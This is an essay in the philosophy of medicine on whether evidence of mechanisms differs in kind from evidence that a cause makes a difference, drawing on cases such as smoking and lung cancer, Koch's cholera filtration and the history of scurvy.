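# Whether mechanistic and difference-making evidence are really distinct kinds

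## That a cause makes a difference, and how it does so

Philosophers of medicine distinguish two kinds of evidence for a causal claim, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. One kind bears on whether smoking makes a difference, that is, whether fewer people would get lung cancer if fewer people smoked. The other bears on the mechanism, the parts and processes in the body through which tobacco smoke produces a tumour. Philosophers have argued over this distinction since 2007, when Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that causal claims in the health sciences rest on both kinds. Some critics doubt that the two kinds are distinct, because biologists discover mechanisms by running experiments and looking for correlations, which is also how anyone discovers that a cause makes a difference.

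### Correlation and confounding

Lung cancer was rare in most rich countries until the early twentieth century. Then recorded deaths began to rise, especially among men in cities. In the UK, new cases in men rose about fifteenfold, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a review of the epidemiology. Men had taken up smoking in large numbers over the same years, but doctors could think of other explanations. They might have become better at detecting the disease, or the rise might have been caused by car exhaust, which men breathed more of than women.

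Case-control studies published in German in 1939 and 1943 compared the smoking histories of people who had lung cancer with those of people who had no cancer. The comparison group matters because about 80% of British men smoked in 1950, as Kinlen notes in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (2005). Doctors who noticed that most of their male lung cancer patients smoked therefore had little evidence that smoking caused the disease. They needed to know whether the patients smoked more than other people.

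*Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) uses "correlation" broadly, for any probabilistic dependence between two variables. Smoking (S) and lung cancer (L) are correlated in this sense when P(L | S), the probability of lung cancer among smokers, differs from P(L), the probability in the population as a whole. The relation is symmetric, because whenever it holds, P(S | L) also differs from P(S). No one can therefore tell from a correlation alone which variable is the cause, or whether either is.

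The best-known problem is confounding, in which a third factor produces the correlation. For example, a gene might make people both fond of cigarettes and prone to lung cancer. Smokers would then get lung cancer more often than non-smokers even if smoking were harmless.

How strong would such a gene have to be? Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that carriers of the gene have r times the risk of everyone else. If a fraction p of smokers and a smaller fraction q of non-smokers carry it, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is

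(1 + p(r − 1)) / (1 + q(r − 1)).

This ratio cannot exceed r or p/q. So if smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, the gene must multiply the risk at least tenfold and be at least ten times as common among smokers. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes a classic statement of this argument, which ends with the remark that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

The Royal College of Physicians gave another reason in 1971: a genetic hypothesis cannot account for the enormous rise in deaths over half a century, because a population's genes do not change that fast. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, objected that the recorded death rates for men and women had risen nearly in step, although women took up cigarettes some thirty years later. If his figures were right, they counted against attributing the recorded rise to smoking, but they did not make the genetic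 hypothesis more plausible. Burch lost the argument, and Richard Doll, whose work with Austin Bradford Hill did most to implicate smoking, lived to see their conclusion generally accepted.

Confounding is only one of the ways in which a correlation can come about without the causal link that it suggests. Clarke and colleagues go through several others:

- Chance can produce a correlation in a small sample when the population has none.
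- Two quantities can rise over the same period for unrelated reasons. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice are correlated because both have gone up.
- The variables may not be distinct. Phthisis, consumption and scrofula are correlated because all three words refer to tuberculosis.
- The causation may run the other way. Mud goes with rain, but nobody thinks that mud brings rain on.

The early case against cigarettes was open to most of these doubts. Smoking and lung cancer had risen together, but that alone was no better evidence of causation than the parallel rise in bread prices and sea levels, and the number of cars was rising too.

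### Interventions and difference-making

A cause differs from a mere correlate in that changing it can change the effect. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this contrast between observing a value and setting it. If X is the barometer reading and Y is the storm, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of a storm given that one observes the reading x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability given that one forces the reading to be x. Forcing the reading, unlike observing it, leaves the probability of a storm unchanged.

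Not every way of forcing a value will do. Suppose a doctor hands out a useless drug and the patients recover faster, because taking a pill has raised their hopes. The doctor changed who took the drug, and recovery changed, yet the drug did nothing. To exclude such cases, the philosopher James Woodward reserves the word "intervention" for a change to X that meets four conditions with respect to an outcome Y:

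1. It alone settles the value of X, overriding whatever normally would.
2. It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. (The doctor's pill fails here.)
3. It does not itself come from something that affects Y by a route bypassing X. An experimenter who sets the barometer after a look at the weather fails this one.
4. It leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those lying on the path through X.

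In short, an intervention is a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. It can be a human action or a natural event, as long as it meets the four conditions.

Woodward (2013) holds in *Mechanistic Explanation* that X causes Y, in given background conditions, if and only if some possible intervention on X in those conditions would change Y or the probability distribution of Y. This relation is difference-making. Smoking makes a difference to lung cancer if changing whether people smoke, without affecting their lungs in any other way, would change how likely they are to get the disease.

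Difference-making and correlation can each occur without the other. A barometer reading correlates with storms but makes no difference to them. Conversely, suppose doctors give a helpful drug only to their sickest patients. Those who take it may recover no more often than those who do not, in which case the drug is not correlated with recovery, even though it makes a real difference to each person who takes it. Statistical evidence, meaning evidence of a correlation drawn from measurements of many cases, therefore needs further support before it shows difference-making. Woodward's condition also concerns what *would* happen, so the claim that smoking causes lung cancer can be true and well supported even though no one has randomly assigned thousands of people to thirty years of smoking.

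The usual way to get that assurance is a randomised trial. Researchers assign the treatment by chance, so that patients' age, wealth, genes and other traits have no systematic influence on who gets it. Clarke and colleagues describe an early example, the test of Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine at Pouilly-le-Fort in 1881. Pasteur's team divided fifty sheep at random into two equal groups, vaccinated one group, and later injected all fifty with a lethal dose of anthrax bacilli. All twenty-five unvaccinated sheep died of anthrax. Twenty-four of the vaccinated sheep stayed healthy, and the other, a pregnant ewe, died of complications of the pregnancy.

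Few trials turn out so cleanly. Randomisation is certain to remove confounding only in the limit of an infinitely large trial, and in a real one the healthier patients may happen to land in one group. Patients may also guess which treatment they are getting, which brings back the placebo problem. Clarke and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2001 that found a correlation between how long patients with bloodstream infections stayed in hospital and prayers said for them afterwards, but they do not conclude that the prayers worked.

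### Mechanisms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that even a perfect trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery without giving any idea of how the drug acts. Pasteur's sheep trial, for example, provided strong evidence that the vaccine protected against anthrax, but nobody could have learned from the number of deaths what the vaccine did in the sheep's bodies.

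How a cause makes a difference is a question about a mechanism. Clarke and colleagues use Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson's definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon comprises "entities and activities organized in such a way that they are responsible for" it. In the case of smoking, the entities include chemicals in tar, enzymes, the cells that line the airways and the DNA in those cells. The activities include enzymes converting some of the chemicals into forms that bind to DNA, and cells making errors when they copy the damaged stretch. The organisation is where and in what order these activities happen. The damage has to fall on genes that control cell division, and it has to build up over years.

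The definition is deliberately permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects several stricter ones that philosophers have proposed. Some require a mechanism to work regularly, and others require parts that one could alter separately. A minimal definition very close to Illari and Williamson's has since become widely accepted because it also covers mechanisms that operate only once or serve no function.

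Woodward, working from his own account of causation, describes a contraption in which turning the handle of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book. Someone who knows only that the handle controls the page knows a difference-making relation and may well find it baffling. Explaining it requires filling in the steps between: the handle opens the drawer, the drawer pushes a golf ball off a platform, the ball pulls a string, and so on. For Woodward, each step is a further difference-making relation. He therefore takes a mechanism to be made up of the same kind of relation as the overall one between handle and page, though its parts must also have the right arrangement in space and time.

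Clarke and colleagues describe a case from the history of cholera that involves both kinds of evidence. In 1892 a serious outbreak struck Hamburg. Neighbouring Altona lay downstream on the Elbe and received Hamburg's sewage, yet it was almost free of the disease. Altona, unlike Hamburg, filtered its water slowly through sand. The comparison strongly suggested that filtering prevented cholera, but Max von Pettenkofer, Robert Koch's opponent, rejected that conclusion. Koch, who had isolated the cholera bacterium in 1884, proposed that the sand removed it from the water. He could test this by counting bacteria before and after filtration. The counts matched his prediction, and his view became generally accepted.

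### The Russo-Williamson thesis

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, turned this pattern into a general claim: when researchers in the health sciences call something a cause, they rely on evidence of a physical mechanism as well as evidence of probabilistic dependence. Philosophers now call it the Russo-Williamson thesis. Its standard wording comes from Clarke and colleagues, whose article went online in December 2013 and into print in 2014. To establish in medicine that A is a cause of B, they write, one normally needs to establish two things:

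- A and B are "suitably correlated", which typically means that they are probabilistically dependent given B's other known causes.
- A mechanism connects A with B and "can account for the difference that A makes to B".

The thesis concerns how people find out about causes. EBM+, a project that promotes the use of evidence of mechanisms in medicine, stresses that the thesis leaves open what causation is. Someone can accept it and still agree with Woodward that causation consists in difference-making alone. The word "normally" in the thesis also allows for exceptions.

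The wording is loose because the clause about mechanisms assumes that A makes a difference to B, which a suitable correlation does not establish in Woodward's sense. A and B can be dependent given all the *known* causes of B because of a cause that nobody knows about. Other statements of the thesis also mix correlation with difference-making. A summary from the University of Kent says that a "difference-making relationship" may be a statistical association. Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, apply the label "difference-making" to a family of theories, including ones on which a cause is roughly something that raises the probability of its effect. Woodward's narrower sense is better because without it the barometer would be hard to tell from a cause.

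Sorting actual evidence under the two headings is not straightforward either. In 1965 Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal, including its strength, consistency across studies and biological plausibility, and whether a larger dose brings a larger effect (the dose-response relation). In their 2010 paper, Russo and Williamson count the dose-response relation as evidence of difference-making only. In a later paper with Clarke and other colleagues, they count it as an indicator of both correlation and a mechanism. Both papers put experimental evidence under both headings.

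### Why medicine cares about the distinction

These questions matter outside philosophy because medicine now grades its evidence. Members of the evidence-based medicine movement want doctors to base treatment on the best current evidence, and they have drawn up explicit rankings of what counts as best. Under GRADE, which Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has recommended, a randomised trial starts as high-quality evidence, an observational study as low, and anything else as very low. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine uses five levels, and places "mechanism-based reasoning" at the lowest for questions about whether a treatment works.

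GRADE allows observational evidence to move up two grades if the risk in one group is more than five times that in the other and nothing serious threatens the studies' validity. A link as strong as that between smoking and lung cancer can therefore be rated high without a trial. The rules that Clarke and colleagues reproduce include no comparable upgrade for a well-understood mechanism.

There is a sensible reason for the rankings. Bodies are complicated, and a drug that should work, given everything known about one mechanism, may fail because another mechanism counteracts it. Clarke and colleagues accept this, but want evidence of mechanisms to be considered alongside trials, not ranked below them. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (Broadbent 2011) describes two opposing views in epidemiologists' own writings: a "mechanistic stance", on which nobody should infer a cause without identifying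 the mechanism, and a "black box stance", on which epidemiologists can and should infer causes from the evidence they have, without identifying the mechanism.

In the 1940s, statistical evidence was the kind that ranked lower. Sir Ernest Kennaway used post-mortem certificates to connect lung cancer with cigarettes, but according to the history *Medicine and the Public*, his work carried little weight because his contemporaries did not regard statistical correlation as a legitimate way to explain a disease.

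Ranking the two sorts of evidence presupposes that one can tell them apart, and Koch's bacterial counts show how hard that is. One could say that the counts are a different kind of evidence from the comparison of Hamburg with Altona, because Koch got them by examining the water and not by counting the sick. One could also say that both are ordinary measurements that concern different things, since the comparison bears on whether filtering prevents cholera and the counts bear on how it does. Clarke and colleagues, following Illari, read the thesis this way. Or one could say that Koch had merely found that filtering makes a difference to the bacteria in the water, which is one more difference-making relation, described in finer detail.

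## Evidence about a mechanism versus a mechanistic kind of evidence

The phrase "mechanistic evidence" can mean either a special type of evidence or evidence about a mechanism, as Illari (2011) pointed out in *Mechanistic evidence*. A fingerprint on a window frame, for example, is forensic evidence and may be evidence of a burglary. "Forensic" describes the type of evidence, while "of a burglary" describes what it is evidence of. A neighbour who saw someone climb in can supply evidence of the same burglary without any forensic work.

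On the type reading, the Russo-Williamson thesis requires two types of evidence to show that smoking causes lung cancer. On the object reading, it requires evidence for two claims, that smoking and lung cancer are correlated and that a mechanism links them, but this evidence can be of any type. Clarke and colleagues note that a randomised trial could in principle support both claims by itself if it were so large and careful that nothing but causation could plausibly explain its result. The trial would show the correlation and, by making other explanations implausible, give reason to think that some mechanism is responsible. On the type reading, researchers would still need evidence of the mechanistic type.

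Clarke and colleagues follow Illari in taking the object reading, but Marchionni and Reijula (2018), in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, doubt that they keep to it. Evidence hierarchies rank methods, so anyone who complains that these hierarchies place evidence of mechanisms too low seems to assume that such evidence comes from methods of its own. The wording of Clarke and colleagues' article partly supports this doubt. Its abstract contrasts evidence of correlation "produced by statistical trials" with evidence of mechanisms "produced by other methods". A footnote also treats what the Oxford Centre calls mechanism-based reasoning as roughly equivalent to evidence of mechanisms, although reasoning is something people do with evidence.

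The complaint does not require a mechanistic type of evidence, though. Much of what doctors know about mechanisms comes from laboratory experiments, autopsies and case reports, all of which rank low. A reviewer who reads only the top-ranked studies will miss most of it, even if some trials also provide evidence of mechanisms. Someone who accepts the object reading can make this complaint, because it is about where evidence of mechanisms tends to come from.

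### Which mechanism, and how much evidence

Illari raised two further questions about the thesis: which mechanism or mechanisms researchers need evidence of, and how much evidence of them they need.

Hormone replacement therapy shows why the distinction matters. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick 2011) describes an account in which oestrogen lowers the concentration of fats in the blood, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely, all of which should prevent heart attacks. The benefit seemed to be confirmed by studies that compared women who took the hormones with women who did not, one of which followed about six thousand women for ten years or more. But in 2002, a randomised trial suggested that the hormones made women more likely to die of heart disease.

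The treatment could be harmful even if every step in the account were correct, because oestrogen could also do damage by another route. Illari, in *Who's afraid of mechanisms?*, calls this the problem of masking. The thesis therefore has to concern the combined effect of all the mechanisms that link a treatment to an outcome. Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, notes that Yafeng Shan and Jon Williamson now use the term "mechanism complex" to make explicit that researchers must also show that no counteracting mechanism cancels the one they have found. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, add that the mechanism must operate in enough people to account for the size of the correlation, since a drug may act as described in only a few of those who take it.

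Illari warns against requiring too little or too much evidence of a mechanism. A story about how a treatment might work is only a hypothesis, and people rarely if ever have full knowledge of a mechanism.

Much depends on where one sets the requirement between these extremes. Howick offers several counterexamples to the Russo-Williamson thesis. People took aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and surgeons treat the tremors of Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation without being sure how it works. These cases refute the claim that doctors must know the details of a mechanism before they can establish that a treatment works. They don't refute the claim that doctors need good reason to believe that *some* mechanism exists, because anyone who has seen aspirin work repeatedly has such a reason. Illari concludes that the thesis is "both true and false", supporting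 two weaker versions of it and rejecting the stronger ones.

The weak requirement may be too easy to meet. Jon Williamson wrote to Howick that evidence that a linking mechanism exists mattered most, and that a randomised trial could provide it. Howick replied that he did not see how, unless one also assumed that every effect has a mechanism. That assumption is hardly controversial in medicine, and relying on it is not circular. But given this assumption, any trial good enough to show that a drug works is also good enough to show that the drug has a mechanism, so the trial alone satisfies the thesis. The thesis requires further evidence only when the trials leave room for doubt. Parkkinen and colleagues more or less accept this. They allow that clinical studies can establish causation by themselves if several independent studies of sufficient quality consistently find a large enough correlation,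 but they think this is rare.

### Knowledge, reasoning and evidence

Williamson worried that he and Howick were talking at cross-purposes, and they largely were. Williamson meant evidence that a mechanism exists, whereas Howick meant arguments that start from one. Howick defines mechanistic reasoning as "an inferential chain (or web)" that links a treatment, by way of the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that matters to patients, such as living longer or feeling better. In the hormone case, the chain runs from how the body absorbs and processes the drug, to the binding of oestrogen to receptors on various cells, to blood fats and clots, and finally to heart attacks. Howick holds that even a true description of a mechanism is no evidence that a treatment works until someone draws such an inference from it.

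Marchionni and Reijula distinguish both mechanistic reasoning and evidence of a mechanism from what they call mechanistic knowledge. They use this term for a field's ideas about mechanisms, from well-confirmed theories to mere hypotheses. Calling a hypothesis knowledge is odd, but even a well-confirmed theory may not apply to a particular case. Evidence of a mechanism, as they understand it, is evidence about which causal pathway is at work in that case.

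Critics of evidence of mechanisms often overlook these differences. For years, doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable cot deaths. Critics cite the case to show that relying on mechanisms is dangerous. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that in many such cases nobody had evaluated the evidence for the supposed mechanism, and that often there was little more than a compelling story. In Marchionni and Reijula's terms, the doctors had a hypothesis and an inference from it, but no evidence that babies on their backs choked more often.

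Drugs against irregular heartbeat are a harder case. People who have had a heart attack are more likely than others to have an irregular heartbeat and to die suddenly, so doctors expected that suppressing the irregularity would save lives. A large trial then found that the drugs increased mortality. Parkkinen and colleagues argue that there had been little reason to treat a steadier heartbeat as a sign that fewer patients would die, though they admit they are judging in hindsight. Their defence would be more convincing if someone had pointed out this weakness in the reasoning before the trial. Still, the case shows why the three notions need separate names. Researchers can have excellent evidence that a drug suppresses irregular heartbeats, which is evidence about part of a mechanism, and still be wrong to infer that patients who take it will live longer.

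### Method

If there is a mechanistic kind of evidence, something other than what it is evidence about must set it apart. Marchionni and Reijula collect four candidates from the literature and reject them all. The most natural candidate is method. A trial treats the body as a black box, so finding out what happens inside seems to require other methods, such as experiments on cells or close study of individual patients.

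Those methods do provide evidence of mechanisms, but so do many others. Parkkinen and colleagues list medical imaging, autopsies, animal experiments, computer simulations and established theory, along with randomised trials and other clinical studies. Often several methods contribute to one discovery. Abacavir, a drug against HIV, caused a life-threatening reaction in about 5% of the people who took it, and at first nobody could tell who was at risk. Researchers noticed that several similar reactions to other drugs involved a particular group of immune-system molecules. This analogy suggested where in the mechanism to look, but they had to compare patients' genes to find that the reaction to abacavir occurred only in people with one variant of a gene for such a molecule.

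A single experiment can also serve both purposes. People tend to keep whatever option they get if they do nothing. Countries that register everyone as an organ donor unless they object, for example, have far more registered donors than countries where people have to sign up. Marchionni and Reijula discuss three explanations of this default effect:

- Choosing takes effort, and people who are unsure what they want avoid it by leaving things as they are.
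- People take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- People weigh losses more heavily than gains, and they count as a loss whatever they would give up by leaving the default.

A laboratory experiment can provide evidence both that the effect exists and about which explanation is right. Suppose volunteers choose between a low and a high rate of saving for retirement, and the experimenter picks each person's default at random. If 70% choose the high rate when it is the default and 30% when the low rate is, the default has shifted the choice by 40 percentage points. Now suppose half the volunteers learn that a coin toss picked their default, so they can't take it as advice. If the shift in that group is only 10 points, then most of the effect came from people treating the default as a recommendation. If it is still 40 points, the result counts against that explanation. The experimenter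 uses the same method throughout, assigning people at random and counting their choices.

The same is true outside the laboratory. According to the broken-windows theory in criminology, minor crime leads to serious crime because potential offenders see broken windows and similar signs of disorder and conclude that nobody gets punished. One way to test a policy based on this theory is to have the police crack down on minor offences in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and see whether serious crime falls. The economists Jens Ludwig, Jeffrey Kling and Sendhil Mullainathan contrast this with what they call a mechanism experiment, which might randomise the visual cues themselves. For instance, a city could repair broken windows in randomly chosen streets and leave policing unchanged. If serious crime did not fall there, that would count against the proposed mechanism, even if the crackdown had worked.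 The crackdown might have worked because the police arrested people who would have gone on to commit worse crimes. Both tests are randomised field experiments, which people usually regard as the model source of statistical evidence.

Laboratory biology also uses statistics. In *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, Fiorentino and Dammann examined a 2014 article that identified a hormone and showed, among other things, that it makes mice use more energy. Of the 50 parts of the article's figures, 44 were graphs that pooled repeated measurements to show that a difference in one variable was associated with a difference in another.

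Direct observation is the most promising candidate for a method that gives evidence only of mechanisms, but people can also directly observe overall effects, as when a surgeon clamps an artery and sees the bleeding stop. Fiorentino and Dammann describe a microscope video in which a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, moves towards a yeast cell and engulfs it. Viewers can see the engulfing and don't have to infer it from a correlation. But Fiorentino and Dammann believe that such recordings are still relatively uncommon in the health sciences, and the researchers who made this one went on to compare how macrophages moved towards normal and mutant yeast.

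### Numbers and words

Trials give numerical estimates, such as the number of deaths a drug prevents per thousand patients. Descriptions of mechanisms are often in words, such as "statins block an enzyme that the liver needs to make cholesterol". The political scientist David Waldner thinks this difference is fundamental. To explain why pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster, he says, one has to describe combustion and the relation between torque and force. Adding more variables between the pedal and the speed would not be enough.

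Waldner may be right about what makes a good explanation, but what kind of evidence supports it is a separate question. Engineers know how torque relates to force because they have measured both. Koch's evidence about the sand filters was also numerical, since it consisted of bacterial counts. Marchionni and Reijula add that even in medicine, researchers often cannot observe the process linking cause to effect and must infer it from correlations. The idea of a continuous physical process is even less useful in the social sciences. The mechanism behind a default may consist of people's beliefs about who set it and why, which researchers can study with interviews, questionnaires or experiments like the coin-toss one.

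Williamson (2025), who defends evidence of mechanisms, concedes in *Is causal inference just statistical inference?* that inference about mechanisms is "not wholly distinct" from statistical inference, because some studies of mechanisms use statistical methods. But he denies that it is simply a variety of statistical inference, because qualitative studies can also provide valuable evidence of mechanisms. He is right on both counts, but if some of this evidence is quantitative and some qualitative, then neither property can distinguish evidence of mechanisms as a type.

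Evidence that a cause makes a difference is not always statistical either. Brendan Clarke has argued this for very rare genetic disorders. If nearly everyone with a certain mutation has the disease and nobody without it does, doctors can conclude from a handful of patients that the mutation matters, without estimating any probabilities. Fiorentino and Dammann object that the conclusion still depends on the mutation and the disease occurring together in several people, not just one. That is fair, but a handful of patients who all fit the pattern is very different from the large comparative studies at the top of the evidence hierarchies.

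### One case and many

Why would anyone look for evidence about single cases? One reason is that a trial estimates an average, which may be a poor guide to what happens to any particular person. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sets out the reasoning with an equation for the outcome y of a person u:

y(u) = β(u)x(u) + w(u)

Here x(u) is 1 if person u gets the treatment and 0 if not, w(u) stands for all the other influences on the outcome, and β(u) is what the treatment adds for that person. If the treatment is unrelated to β and w, as randomisation is meant to ensure, the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups is an unbiased estimate of the average of β. Nobody can observe β(u) itself, because that would require seeing how the same person fares both with and without the treatment. An average of 1 could mean that the treatment adds 1 for everyone, or that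 it adds 4 for half the people and takes away 2 from the other half.

Process tracing is meant to go beyond averages by following the steps from cause to effect in a single case. *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity* (Cartwright 2021) proposes a version in which the investigator sets out, for each step, the general principle by which it leads to the next, the other factors that must be in place, and anything that might disrupt it.

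One of her examples is a plan to reduce burglaries in Headington Quarry, a part of Oxford, by putting gates across the alleys behind the houses. An investigator might ask whether burglars there usually get in from the back, whether residents will keep the gates locked, and whether burglars will switch to front doors or the next street. The answers would give good reason to expect the gates to work or fail there, without a control group. This evidence has as good a claim as any to be called mechanistic because of its form.

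Yet a lot of evidence of mechanisms concerns whole populations. The experiment with visual cues compares many streets and doesn't require tracing any individual offender's reasoning. Process tracing might suggest that some people follow a default because they take it as a recommendation, and others because it spares them effort. But as Marchionni and Reijula point out, it takes statistics to show how many people are in each group.

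Conversely, evidence about a single case may not be evidence about a mechanism. In an n-of-1 trial, a doctor gives one patient a drug in some weeks and a placebo in others, in random order, and compares the weeks. Clarke and colleagues count this as a statistical trial because such a trial requires many occasions on which a drug is or isn't taken, rather than many patients. The doctor may learn that the drug relieves this patient's pain without knowing how it does so.

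Process tracing has no method of its own either. Cartwright's main argument is that tracing a process calls for many different kinds of method. To find out how burglars get in, for example, the investigator would probably turn to police records and count. Cartwright also does not restrict process tracing to individuals. She uses "a single case" to mean one particular setting, and the effect may be the average improvement of all the twelve-year-olds in a school district.

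### Levels

Many people think a mechanism operates at a lower level than the phenomenon it explains. On this view, we have to look at how individual people behave to explain why unemployment leads to crime, and at cells and molecules to explain why smoking causes cancer. Evidence of a mechanism would then be evidence about smaller things than the cause and effect.

This often works in medicine, because doctors usually care about causes and effects in whole patients, and drugs and toxins act on patients' cells, but it fails as a general rule. Fiorentino and Dammann consider how an antidepressant might make someone happier. Part of the pathway is a change in how quickly the patient's cells take up serotonin. Another part may be a change in how the patient's family get on, which involves more people than the patient. In Woodward's contraption, the drawer, golf ball and string that connect the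 handle to the page are no smaller or more basic than the handle.

It is also hard to say which lower level would be the right one. Marchionni and Reijula ask why the mechanism of the default effect should be psychological, when one could in principle go further down, to the neurons involved. Knowing about the neurons would be of little help to someone deciding whether to change the default for a pension scheme, because it matters more whether employees trust whoever set the default.

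Evidence from a lower level does not necessarily reveal a mechanism, either. In the hormone study that Fiorentino and Dammann examined, mice had higher levels of two inflammatory molecules when researchers induced them to produce the hormone. The finding is entirely about molecules, but by itself it shows only that more of the hormone led to more of the other molecules. It doesn't show how, just as a trial can show that a drug lowers the death rate without showing how the drug does so.

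### What survives

A defender of the type reading could say that the four features form a cluster. Typical mechanistic evidence, on this view, comes from the laboratory, is qualitative, concerns single cases and lies at a lower level, even if no one of these is essential. The trouble is that the features do not go together closely enough. Here are five of the examples side by side:

| Evidence | Method | Form | Cases | What it bears on |
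|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch's bacterial counts | laboratory measurement | numbers | samples of water | how filtering prevents cholera |
| Randomised visual cues | field experiment | numbers | many streets | how minor crime leads to serious crime |
| Defaults set by coin toss | laboratory experiment | numbers | many volunteers | why people keep defaults |
| Tracing the effect of alley gates | inspection, interviews, police records | words and numbers | one district | how gates might prevent burglary |
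| n-of-1 trial | randomised trial | numbers | one patient | whether a drug helps that patient |

Only the bacterial counts are at a clearly lower level than the cause and effect in question. The first four rows have little in common except that, as the last column shows, each concerns how a cause produces its effect. The n-of-1 trial uses the same method as the experiment on defaults and, like the alley gates example, focuses on a single case, but it is the only row that concerns just whether there is an effect.

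The remaining difference between mechanistic and difference-making evidence is what each is about. The claim that smoking makes a difference to lung cancer is distinct from the claim that it does so by damaging DNA in the cells of the airways, and researchers can have good evidence for either without having much for the other. Marchionni and Reijula would not dispute this. In their view, the evidence differs only in which variables it concerns, so evidence about the steps of a pathway is itself evidence of difference-making.

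This matters for medicine because some critics of the evidence hierarchies want a separate grading scheme for mechanistic evidence. If mechanistic evidence is not a distinct type, such a scheme cannot simply be a list of methods, because randomised experiments would have to appear in both it and the existing scheme. Marchionni and Reijula go further and say that mechanistic evidence does not belong in a ranking of methods at all. Reviewers could still assess how well a particular study supports a particular claim about a mechanism, but they would first have to ask what the study is evidence of.

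Evidence about mechanisms and evidence about correlations may also call for different precautions. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to examine studies of both, and argue in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* that the two types of study are prone to different and independent kinds of bias. Illari gives a simple version of the idea. Finding a linking mechanism makes it less likely that a correlation is due to a common cause, and finding a correlation shows that a mechanism is not masked by others.

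Neither advantage requires a special type of evidence. Two ordinary statistical studies can have different weaknesses if they measure different things. For example, other differences between Hamburg and Altona could not have affected how many bacteria Koch found on either side of a sand filter. But the weaknesses are only partly independent. Fiorentino and Dammann point out that chance, confounding and bias can mislead researchers about each step of a mechanism inferred from associations, just as they can about the overall effect. Evidence of a mechanism then has its own weakness as well as the one Illari ascribes to correlations.

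## The objection that mechanisms are themselves established by intervention and correlation

Even if evidence of a mechanism differs from evidence of difference-making only in what it is about, the difference may be smaller than it looks. A mechanism is a series of causes and effects, and researchers have to find out about these as they find out about any others. Critics of the distinction therefore argue as follows:

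1. A mechanism linking a cause to an effect consists of causal links.
2. Each link is a difference-making relation.
3. Researchers establish difference-making relations through interventions and correlations.
4. So evidence of a mechanism is difference-making evidence about smaller steps.

One link in the mechanism by which smoking causes lung cancer is that chemicals in tar damage DNA. A biologist can test this by exposing some cells to the chemicals, leaving similar cells unexposed, and comparing their DNA. The experiment is a small controlled trial on cells instead of patients.

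The conclusion makes two claims. The first, about content, is that evidence of a mechanism is always evidence that one thing makes a difference to another. This follows from the first two premises, provided that a mechanism consists only of causal links. The second, about method, is that researchers get such evidence only through interventions and correlations. This follows only if premise 3 means that nothing else could support a causal link.

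### Four versions

Marchionni and Reijula defend the claim about content with their "componential difference-making account", on which evidence of a mechanism is evidence about difference-making relations among the components of the pathway from cause to effect. For example, evidence that the default savings rate makes a difference relates two variables, the default and how much people save. Evidence of the mechanism adds a mediator, a variable on the path between them, such as employees' belief that the default is a recommendation. Both sorts of evidence bear on what would happen if someone intervened on a variable.

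The account also covers variables that are not on the path but affect how well it works. If people stick with a default because choosing takes effort, the default may have less effect on people who have plenty of time to compare the options. Evidence about time pressure then counts as evidence of the mechanism, whereas evidence about a confounder does not. Marchionni and Reijula claim only that this is the information policymakers need, not that a mechanism is nothing more than a set of such variables. They accept evidence from any method, so they don't need the claim about method.

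In *Mechanistic Causation*, Psillos and Ioannidis (2019) hold that a mechanism is a network of difference-making relations, and that evidence for the mechanism "just is" evidence for those relations. Ioannidis and Psillos (2022) restate the view in *Mechanisms as Causal Pathways* and add that it is neutral about the metaphysics of mechanisms.

Their main example is scurvy, which killed an estimated two million or more sailors between 1500 and 1800. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy aboard HMS *Salisbury*, kept them in one place on the same basic diet, and gave each of six pairs a different remedy, such as cider, vinegar or sea water. The pair who got oranges and lemons recovered best. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two was fit for duty.

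Lind had found something that made a difference to scurvy, but he had no idea how it worked, and he still thought damp air was the main cause of the disease. In 1795 the physician Gilbert Blane persuaded the Admiralty to issue lemon juice on all Royal Navy ships. Even then, people thought the acid in the juice cured scurvy.

Researchers found the mediator in the twentieth century, partly by luck. In 1907 two Norwegian physicians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, fed guinea pigs grain and flour to study another disease, beriberi, but the animals got scurvy instead. Guinea pigs, unlike most animals, can't make their own vitamin C. In 1912 Casimir Funk proposed that both diseases come from the lack of a particular substance in the diet. Albert Szent-Györgyi later isolated an acid, which turned out to be vitamin C, from citrus fruits and adrenal glands. When he and J. L. Svirbely tested it on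 guinea pigs, animals that ate boiled food developed scurvy, while animals whose food contained added acid flourished.

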